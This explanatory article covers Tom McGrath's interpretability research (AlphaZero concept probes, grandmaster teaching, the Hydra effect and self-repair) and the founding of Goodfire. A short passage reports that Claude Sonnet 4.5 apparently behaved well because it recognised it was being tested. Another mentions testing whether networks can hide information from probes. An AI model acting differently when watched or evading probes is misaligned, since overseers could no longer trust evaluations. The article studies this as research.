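# Tom McGrath's interpretability research at DeepMind and its influence on Goodfire

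## McGrath's role at DeepMind and the basic tools of interpretability

Tom McGrath is a machine-learning researcher who worked at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, from 2019 to late 2023. In 2024 he co-founded Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies and edits the inner workings of AI models, and he is its chief scientist. His field is interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes inside. Training automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs improve, but leaves no written record of the rules that result.

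Most of McGrath's work is in mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey McGrath co-wrote, describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, for concrete scientific and engineering ends. In an August 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast on AI, McGrath recalled a long period when interpretability was unfashionable and people suspected that models held nothing meaningful inside, or nothing that anyone could get out. His DeepMind papers, which date largely from that period, examine AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and a large language model.

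The papers are also part of the background of Goodfire, which has grown quickly. In February 2026 it announced a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*.

### From DeepMind to Goodfire

McGrath came to AI from a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics. He told The Cognitive Revolution that around 2016 he had a feeling that AI "could be pretty big", and he moved towards machine learning. He joined DeepMind's safety team, where he discovered that he liked interpretability.

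Interpretability was only part of McGrath's job at DeepMind. In *Thomas McGrath*, his profile on the site of the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, he lists interpretability of AlphaZero and of language models, including the papers on the Hydra effect and copy suppression. He also lists the science of training data, the evaluation of generalist agents that learn by trial and reward, and data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers.

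Some of these interests lasted. In *Research projects I'm interested in*, McGrath wrote that "Nothing in machine learning makes sense except in light of the training data". The same page describes a strategy McGrath learned at DeepMind, which is to choose a hard problem as a "forcing function", one that can't be solved without new techniques. The choice of AlphaZero looks like an example. In comments on the forum LessWrong, McGrath said the chess study was meant to test interpretability ideas "in more challenging domains".

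Sources disagree about when McGrath left DeepMind. Contrary Research, which writes profiles of private companies, says he left Google in March 2024. McGrath's own profile gives late 2023, and he also said 2023 in the interview, so the later date is probably wrong. It may be when he joined South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people deciding what to work on next, but that is a guess. *Safety as a Scientific Pursuit* (2024), a forum post about McGrath's essay of that name, calls him "until recently" a DeepMind researcher, which fits a departure around the turn of the year. In the essay, he favours studying possible dangers through their analogues in existing systems over reasoning about them from theory.

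At South Park Commons, McGrath settled on a question that interpretability researchers often hear, which is what their work is good for. He thought the best test was to start a company. Meanwhile, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam had handed in their notice within a week of each other at RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up where Ho was the founder and Balsam the founding engineer. They wanted to build an interpretability business, and people in the field put them in touch with McGrath, who had already written a document with many of the same ideas. South Park Commons' *Goodfire* lists all three as founders.

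Contrary Research dates the founding to June 2024, and this date fits the other evidence. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's seed funding on 15 August. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host and a very small investor in Goodfire, said in the interview that he had been talking with the founders for a couple of months while they put the company together. McGrath was still chief scientist when he and Balsam returned to The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 for the episode *Don't Fight Backprop*.

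### Who founded the interpretability team

The strongest claims about McGrath's role come from Goodfire. Myra Deng, an early employee, wrote in the funding announcement that McGrath "founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team". Ho used the same verb in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Contrary Research uses "co-found", and Summify, a site of machine-made video summaries, uses "started". On its company page, Goodfire says more cautiously that its team includes "founding members of interpretability efforts" at DeepMind and OpenAI.

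McGrath describes his role even more modestly, and doesn't claim to have founded anything at DeepMind in the MATS profile or when he introduces himself in the 2024 interview. Ho came to Goodfire from RippleMatch and Deng from the investment firm Two Sigma, so neither was obviously in a position to know how DeepMind organised its research, and both had a young company to promote. They may still be right, but "founding member" is about the strongest description the evidence safely supports.

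The papers at least show who worked with whom. McGrath wrote *The Hydra Effect* (July 2023) with Matthew Rahtz, János Kramár, Vladimir Mikulik and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. They thanked Tom Lieberum and Neel Nanda, among others, for discussions. The same month, Lieberum, Rahtz, Kramár, Nanda, Mikulik, Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah published a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, without McGrath. The bibliography of *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) has the author lists for both papers and for the copy suppression paper, which McGrath wrote with Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Cody Rushing and Nanda. Rahtz, Kramár and Mikulik seem to have been the steady core of the early language-model work.

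It is unclear who led the group before Nanda. When he appeared on AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, in February 2023, he was about to join DeepMind's "language model interpretability team", so such a team existed by then. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own podcast, that the lead unexpectedly stepped down a few months after Nanda arrived, and that Nanda ended up running the team "by accident". He did not name the lead. It could have been McGrath, who left in late 2023, or another early member. It is also unclear when the team began and whether its work included the AlphaZero research, which came before the language-model papers.

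### The team after McGrath

Under Nanda the team has changed direction. It published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* around 1 December 2025, and Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. It measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests with a clear outcome that stand in for the real goal.

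One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to break a model's internal state into separate, recognisable features. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging them by how accurately they could reproduce that state from only a few active features at a time. The researchers later decided that they had learned little from those scores and more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that a detector built on such features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They did not rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time.

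One commenter objected to the new plan, arguing that planning around impact steers researchers away from the open-ended curiosity behind most major discoveries. Another thought the old approach's failure had been foreseeable. The change of mind came after McGrath left DeepMind. MATS's *Neel Nanda* dates the start of Nanda's own pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, more than half a year after McGrath's departure.

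The team is still publishing. Joshua Engels has posted the fourth of its informal research updates and a June 2026 paper whose authors include Kramár, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, who all co-authored work with McGrath in 2023. Conmy now works on post-training, the later stage of training, for Google's Gemini models.

### Inside a network

A neural network processes its input in successive steps called *layers*. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. Activations change with the input, whereas the network's parameters are fixed after training. Researchers often save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, during training. By comparing checkpoints, they can see when a piece of knowledge appeared.

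In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer does not replace what came before it. It adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, from which later layers read. McGrath and colleagues write one step of their language model as

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

Here $z^l$ is the residual stream after step $l$, at one token (a word or a piece of a word). $a^l$ is the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^l$ is the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Because these outputs are added to the stream, a researcher can split the final sum into each layer's contribution, and a later layer can cancel or add to what an earlier one contributed.

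A single activation is usually hard to interpret. In the 2024 interview, McGrath gave the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both car wheels and cat ears. Researchers therefore look at many activations together, and the simplest tool for this is a *linear probe*. The researcher picks a concept, such as whether a chess player is in check, and collects many positions for which the answer is known. The researcher then records one layer's activations $z$ on each position and fits a formula $w \cdot z + b$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, to predict the concept. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract. McGrath and colleagues trace the use of probes for studying training to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio.

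In *ablation*, a researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one component's output with something uninformative, and sees how this affects the answer. The replacement can be a row of zeros or the component's output for a different input. The second option has the advantage that the network really produces such values.

### Presence and use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a layer, but not that the network uses it. The weights $w$ are part of the researcher's formula, and the network may not compute anything like that sum. For example, a chess network has to keep track of where the pieces are, and many facts that can be worked out from their positions play no role in its choice of move. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

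In the LessWrong comments, McGrath called the AlphaZero paper "meta-interpretability", a study of whether interpretability should be possible in principle, and recommended its section on the fundamental and practical challenges to probing. His list of project ideas includes testing whether networks might learn to hide information from a probe, by building the probe's result into the training objective and watching how the network's representations respond. He expected that the network could evade the probe, but that it would then take substantially longer to train or generalise substantially worse.

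Intervention gives a different kind of evidence. McGrath and colleagues borrow the notation of causal inference, in which the effect of setting a component $A$ to the value $\tilde{a}$, on an input $x$, is

$$\pi(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = \tilde{a})) - \pi(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the network's output. The "do" is what separates this from a correlation. If a researcher only collected inputs on which $A$ happened to equal $\tilde{a}$, those inputs would have other things in common too, and any of these might explain the output. Setting $A$ by hand cuts it off from its usual causes while the input stays the same, so the difference in the output must come from the change to $A$. As McGrath and colleagues point out, neural networks are unusually good subjects for this. The researcher knows every parameter, can read every variable and can repeat the experiment at will. What is missing is any label saying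 what the variables mean.

The DeepMind team's 2025 statement describes a case from Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, and the researchers suspected that it was behaving well because it recognised that it was being tested. A probe could have provided evidence of that recognition, but not of whether it affected the model's behaviour. Jack Lindsey's group instead subtracted a direction associated with the recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Subtracting a direction may disturb other things as well, but the increase is much better evidence than a probe could give that the recognition had been affecting the results.

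Ablation can mislead a researcher who looks only at the final output. If removing a component changes the answer, the component was doing something on that input. But if the answer stays the same, the researcher can't tell whether the component was idle or later layers made up for the loss.

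## What AlphaZero learned about chess, and what it taught grandmasters

Before the AlphaZero study, researchers had already found recognisable concepts inside some networks, such as neurons in an image classifier that respond to snow or mountain tops. But those networks had learned from human data, and an image classifier even learns categories that people chose for it, so the concepts might have been copied from people. AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human, is a cleaner case because it learned only from games against itself. Any human concept inside it can't have come from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

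AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and produces a probability, called the *prior*, for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores possible continuations, using the network's outputs to decide which ones to follow. AlphaZero's superhuman play comes from both together, but the study covers only the network. The network's main body is a chain of 20 blocks, each of which adds to the output of the one before. Every block produces 16,384 activations, or 256 for each square.

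### How the probes worked

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, the concept of having the bishop pair is

$$c(z^0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has both kinds of bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z^0$ is the position as the network receives it. Other concepts, such as how freely the pieces can move, take a range of values. Many came ready-made from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that judges positions with hand-written terms for material, king safety, threats and so on. The researchers chose this old version so that they could compare their findings with *Game Changer*, a 2019 book about AlphaZero's play. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king.

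They drew positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, which AlphaZero had never seen. Each probe trained on up to 100,000 positions, and the researchers tested it on others. For yes/no concepts they balanced the two answers, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarer ones. Training a probe meant finding the weights

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; L\big(g_w(z^d),\, c(z^0)\big) + \lambda |w|$$

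where $z^d$ is the activations after block $d$, $g_w$ is the linear probe and $L$ is its squared error. The last term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which makes the probe *sparse*. A probe with free use of 16,384 activations might fit accidents in the data.

Sparsity can make a probe miss information that the network encodes, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in the preprint of the same study. Suppose the network marks the square of any enemy queen that it could capture. A sparse probe may keep only the squares where such captures are most common, and so miss captures on other squares.

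For concepts with a range of values, the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation in the concept's value across new positions that the probe accounts for. For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one. Guessing is right half the time, so it scores zero, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$.

The researchers repeated this for all 20 blocks and many checkpoints, and plotted each concept's scores on a grid of depth against training time. They call these grids *what–when–where plots* because they show what the network encodes, when in training it appears and where in the network. The edges of each grid show two baselines, a probe on the raw input and a probe on the untrained network. If a concept scores badly on both but well later, training must have changed how the network represents it. As a third check, probes trained on random labels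 scored zero everywhere.

A rising score means that information about the position has become easier to extract with a weighted sum. The network has not added any information, since everything it computes follows from the input.

### What appeared, and when

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the 1,000,000 training steps. After that point in training, they rose steeply across the network's first blocks and levelled off around the tenth. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that from 64,000 steps, a probe at that depth accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Some concepts, a disproportionate number of which involved pawns, never became readable. Others became readable and then faded. Late in training, Stockfish's material score was harder to recover from the later blocks than from the earlier ones. The network may have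 used the information and dropped it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

In a second analysis, McGrath and colleagues tested which concepts predict the network's estimate of who will win. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the implied values of the pieces approached the conventional ones by 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader terms, material and space began to contribute to the prediction at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to contribute after 8,000 steps, and their contribution grew substantially only from 32,000.

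Opening play changed abruptly soon afterwards. For the first 25,000 steps, the prior was spread almost evenly over the legal moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network adopted standard openings, and the combined probability of four common replies to the king's pawn opening, 1. e4, rose from 20% to 80%. The researchers suggest that the network had by then acquired the concepts needed to recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it, for example by delaying when the network learned one of the concepts.

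AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those in recorded human games became more varied over time. The researchers measured this variety by its entropy, which is 4.32 bits if all 20 possible moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's figure fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86, about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. The human figure rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone opened with 1. e4, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century, still below AlphaZero's. The comparison is rough because the early human figure rests on 135 games, mostly by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner. AlphaZero's training games also had random noise added to encourage exploration.

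Separate training runs did not always lead to the same preferences either. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, the Berlin defence (3...Nf6) and 3...a6, which many players today consider equally good. Of four trained networks, two put 93% and 89% of the probability on the Berlin, and the other two put 89% and 86% on 3...a6.

Before seeing any of the other results, Kramnik studied games between checkpoints from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. He thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude grasp of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp of it and won all 100 of their games. He thought the 64,000-step version improved mainly in king safety, and the 128,000-step version in judging which attacks would succeed. Kramnik was a co-author, but he can't have taken this order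 from the probe results, and it agrees with them well.

Kramnik also remarked that tactical skill seemed to come before positional skill. McGrath and colleagues tested this in the preprint with games from ten tactical and ten positional openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the network gained 365 Elo rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. In the next interval, it gained 152 and 123 points, respectively. Both differences are in the direction Kramnik expected, but they are small.

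McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They attribute this to Stockfish searching deeper while an exchange is under way, which lets its scoring function ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to take the capture into account. This would be a minimal form of looking ahead. The example comes from the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, so it probably wasn't cherry-picked.

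### From correlation to cause

All of this evidence is correlational, since a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues discussed intervening to test for causation, but saw two difficulties. Concepts are entangled, so it is often impossible to change one on the board without changing others. Changing the activations directly avoids this, but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

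Later researchers tried it anyway, mostly on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a transformer version of Leela that handles each square much as a language model handles a token. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved without search but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly so that the best move changed. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position.

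The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than might be expected. Swapping its activations at layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct move enough to reduce its probability from, for example, 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect on average. A probe also identified the landing square of that later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

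This is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than the 12 outliers, though it comes from a different network and from puzzles chosen because they require look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. This behavior depends heavily on the position.

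A working computation may still not determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would play if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these cases, but the last layers usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

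To find out why, they took the Stockfish 8 terms used in the AlphaZero study and measured which ones each layer's favoured moves would improve. Later layers increasingly favoured safer moves. When the researchers shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles in which it had lost the solution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions with this change but lost 129.

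So human chess concepts can help control a chess network as well as describe it. This does not directly validate the AlphaZero probes, because Sandmann and colleagues derived their directions from the effect on the network's output, without training probes.

The 2022 study was also limited because the researchers chose the concepts in advance and could miss anything they hadn't thought of. They began to address this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into recurring patterns without using labels. It gave 36 patterns per block, or 720 in all. One in the third block seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of the patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained. Together with the levelling-off around block 10, this suggests that the researchers' list of concepts didn't cover much of what happens in the second half of the network.

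### Looking for concepts that people lack

The paper ends with the question of whether one can go beyond finding human knowledge and "learn something new". Lisa Schut, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, took up the question with McGrath and four others. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), came out around the time McGrath left DeepMind. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), followed when he was at Goodfire.

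Without labels, they needed another source of examples, and they found it in AlphaZero's search. From a given position the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more present along the chosen line. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the sparsest vector $v$ that meets the condition

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ of the line}$$

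where $z_t^{+}$ is the activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ those at the same step of a worse one. (As written, a vector of zeros would do, so a working version needs something more, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.) For plans whose point is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the chosen line with several worse ones, which branch off at different moves, narrows the possibilities further.

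They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, hoping to find ideas learned late in training. They also focused on late layers, where AlphaZero's own games produced a wider range of activation patterns than human games did.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues tested whether vectors of this kind can affect play by finding vectors for known strategic themes and pushing AlphaZero's activations in those directions. Its score on puzzles with the same themes improved. This is causal evidence from AlphaZero itself, but it concerns familiar human ideas, not the new ones.

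Most candidate vectors were useless or specific to a single position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was *teachable*. They collected *prototypes*, positions in which the vector separated the chosen line from a worse one. They used an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint as the student, choosing one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on prototypes worked better, even when the test used random positions, so part of the benefit may have been general. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

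The second filter tested for *novelty*. The researchers built one set of basic directions from the activations on AlphaZero's games and another from those on grandmaster games, then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from each set. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's set reconstructed it better, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. "Novel" here means only that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human ones, so some player may already have had the idea.

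### Four grandmasters

The preprint's acknowledgements name the players as Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions or leading grandmasters. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores without names:

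| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry is probably a misprint for 7 of 16, which would match both the printed gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's figure of 44%. If so, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%).

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are very small. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small, since the counts imply at least 0.3. The gain might still pass a conventional test, but by less than the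 reported error would indicate. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues describe no grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson, or who studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions. The second kind of control, which the student network had, would have been especially useful. It could have helped show whether the players learned specific concepts or just learned to expect a strange-looking move. The researchers acknowledge the latter possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two tests guards against a systematic difference in difficulty, but with 12 puzzles in each, one test could still have been harder by chance.

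The scores may also understate what the players learned. Schut and colleagues note in the preprint that grandmasters in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, that weakness makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster, studying the idea of giving up material to gain space, found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

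Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and the researchers say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas. They found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. They describe the concept behind the bishop example as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses tactically to place one's own pieces better and hold back the opponent's plans. Its links to known concepts suggest that gaining space and recapturing pieces also play a part.

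## What ablation showed about self-repair in language models

Probing AlphaZero didn't show whether the network used the concepts that the probes found. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a language model, McGrath and colleagues intervened on the model instead. They originally wanted to automate ablation, so that a program could remove components one after another and record the damage. They found that in most layers, and on most prompts, removing a layer hurt the model's answer less than the loss of that layer's own contribution should have. It should have hurt at least that much, and often more, because later layers that depend on the missing output should go wrong too.

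### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, its *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the researchers subtracted the average from each. They then tracked $\hat{\pi}(x)$, the adjusted logit of the token that the intact model ranked first for a prompt $x$.

Setting an attention layer $A$ to another value $\tilde{a}$ changes this logit by $\hat{\pi}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = \tilde{a})) - \hat{\pi}(x)$. This is the *total effect*, since all later layers are free to respond. The *direct effect* is the change when the researcher also holds the rest of the network, $R$, at the values $r(x)$ that it had in the intact run:

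$$\mathrm{DE} = \hat{\pi}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = \tilde{a},\, R = r(x))) - \hat{\pi}(x)$$

There is a shortcut to the direct effect that needs no ablation. The model's final step divides the residual stream by a number $\sigma$ that reflects its overall size (this is *normalisation*) and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Because the stream is a sum of layer outputs, the logit is also a sum. Leaving aside the input itself,

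$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_{l} \left(a^l + m^l\right) \cdot w$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at step $l$, and $w$ holds the matrix's weights for the chosen token. With $\sigma$ fixed, attention layer $l$ contributes exactly $a^l \cdot w / \sigma$. An output borrowed from an unrelated prompt usually contributes almost nothing to this token, so swapping it in removes the layer's contribution, and the direct effect is roughly that contribution with its sign reversed.

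### Layers 18, 20 and 23

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model. They used 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset as prompts, each cut off just before the answer. One stops before naming the sport that Honus Wagner, a baseball player, plays professionally. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with the output it gave on each of 15 other prompts. Single replacements gave noisy results, but on average they brought the ablated layer's contribution close to zero.

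Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, which makes sense if later layers build on their output. The results for later layers were more surprising, and to explain them the researchers measured every layer's contribution before and after each ablation. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 barely changed the contributions of most later attention layers, but layer 20 contributed substantially more to the leading answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

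Several late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less, which also raised the final logit.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how the two reactions combine:

| | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | +4 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +1 | +2.8 |
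| Late MLP layer | −2 | −1 |
| Logit | 3 | 1.8 |

The direct effect is −4 but the total effect is −1.2, so self-repair restores 2.8, or 70% of the loss.

That is about the share McGrath and colleagues found at the middle layers when they extended the analysis to all layers and prompts. They report that the relationship was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how consistently the response tracked the size of the loss across prompts, not how much of the loss was restored. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from the MLP layers, so the most regular pattern in the paper is weaker erasure by those layers. The name "Hydra effect" better suits the growth in layer 20's contribution.

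### Finding circuits and assigning responsibility

Self-repair makes it harder to find *circuits*, small sets of components that together perform a task. Search programs often ablate components and keep the ones whose removal matters, so they can miss a component if the rest of the network compensates for its loss.

The first known case of self-repair came from GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each attention layer contains several *heads* that work in parallel. Three heads in this model copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads, called backup name movers, largely took over the copying.

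A search that ablates one head at a time will underrate the three main heads and may miss the backups, because they matter little until the main heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking places a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. However, the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

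Joint ablation can also expose redundancy that single ablations hide. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, on two small algorithmic tasks, removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from removing them one at a time.

Ablation can still help find circuits despite these problems. McGrath and colleagues note that repair is usually incomplete, so some damage remains to be measured. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda add that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs in it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a component's importance may not change the decision. Mistakes are more likely with borderline components and on tasks where repair is nearly complete.

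Assigning responsibility is harder. If layer 18 supplied the answer, but layer 20 would have supplied most of it without layer 18, the direct effect gives layer 18 much more credit than the total effect does. McGrath and colleagues suggest using the theory of actual causation, which philosophers and computer scientists developed partly for cases with a backup cause. In practice, the choice of measure depends on whether the question is what the layer added to the answer in this run (direct effect) or what the model would lose without it (total effect). Neither measure is complete, because a later MLP layer may erase part of what an attention layer adds.

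### Dropout as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour was caused by *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that GPT-2 was trained with 10% dropout.

The Chinchilla-type model was trained without any dropout and still showed self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis. It shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but dropout could still strengthen the effect in models that use it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one GPT-2 Small head grew with further training on the name task, and lists dropout as a possible cause without testing it. A direct test would compare models that differ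 only in dropout. Liu and colleagues trained such models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but measured their language ability and how easily facts could be edited, not self-repair.

It is unclear why training without dropout would produce this robustness, since nobody ablates layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would give an advantage to a network that can do without it. They call this idea "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. Later researchers have mostly studied how the repair works, and several of their findings suggest that it is a by-product of mechanisms that are useful in an intact model.

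### Copy suppression and normalisation

One such mechanism is copy suppression, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in a single head of GPT-2 Small (*Copy Suppression*, 2023). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". By the researchers' measure, this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact on general text. McGrath advised on the project, and Nanda was the main supervisor.

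Copy suppression produces self-repair because the head responds to the prediction of a copied word. Ablating the components that made the prediction leaves the head with less to suppress. In the name task, this head and a similar one account for 39% of the self-repair by attention heads. The figure excludes MLP layers and comes from one narrow task. Backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the main heads are already copying. When the main heads are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

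Evidence also suggests that copy suppression helps during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stage in training when models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters do worse than chance on a two-way choice. Transplanting the fully trained parameters of a suppressing head into the model at that stage closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to its final performance. Such heads could therefore develop because they improve performance, whether or not they ever compensate for an ablation.

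Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a special task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

Part of the repair did not depend on later layers changing their output. Removing a head's output often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller $\sigma$ and every remaining contribution grows. For example, if $\sigma$ falls by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which could offset much of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

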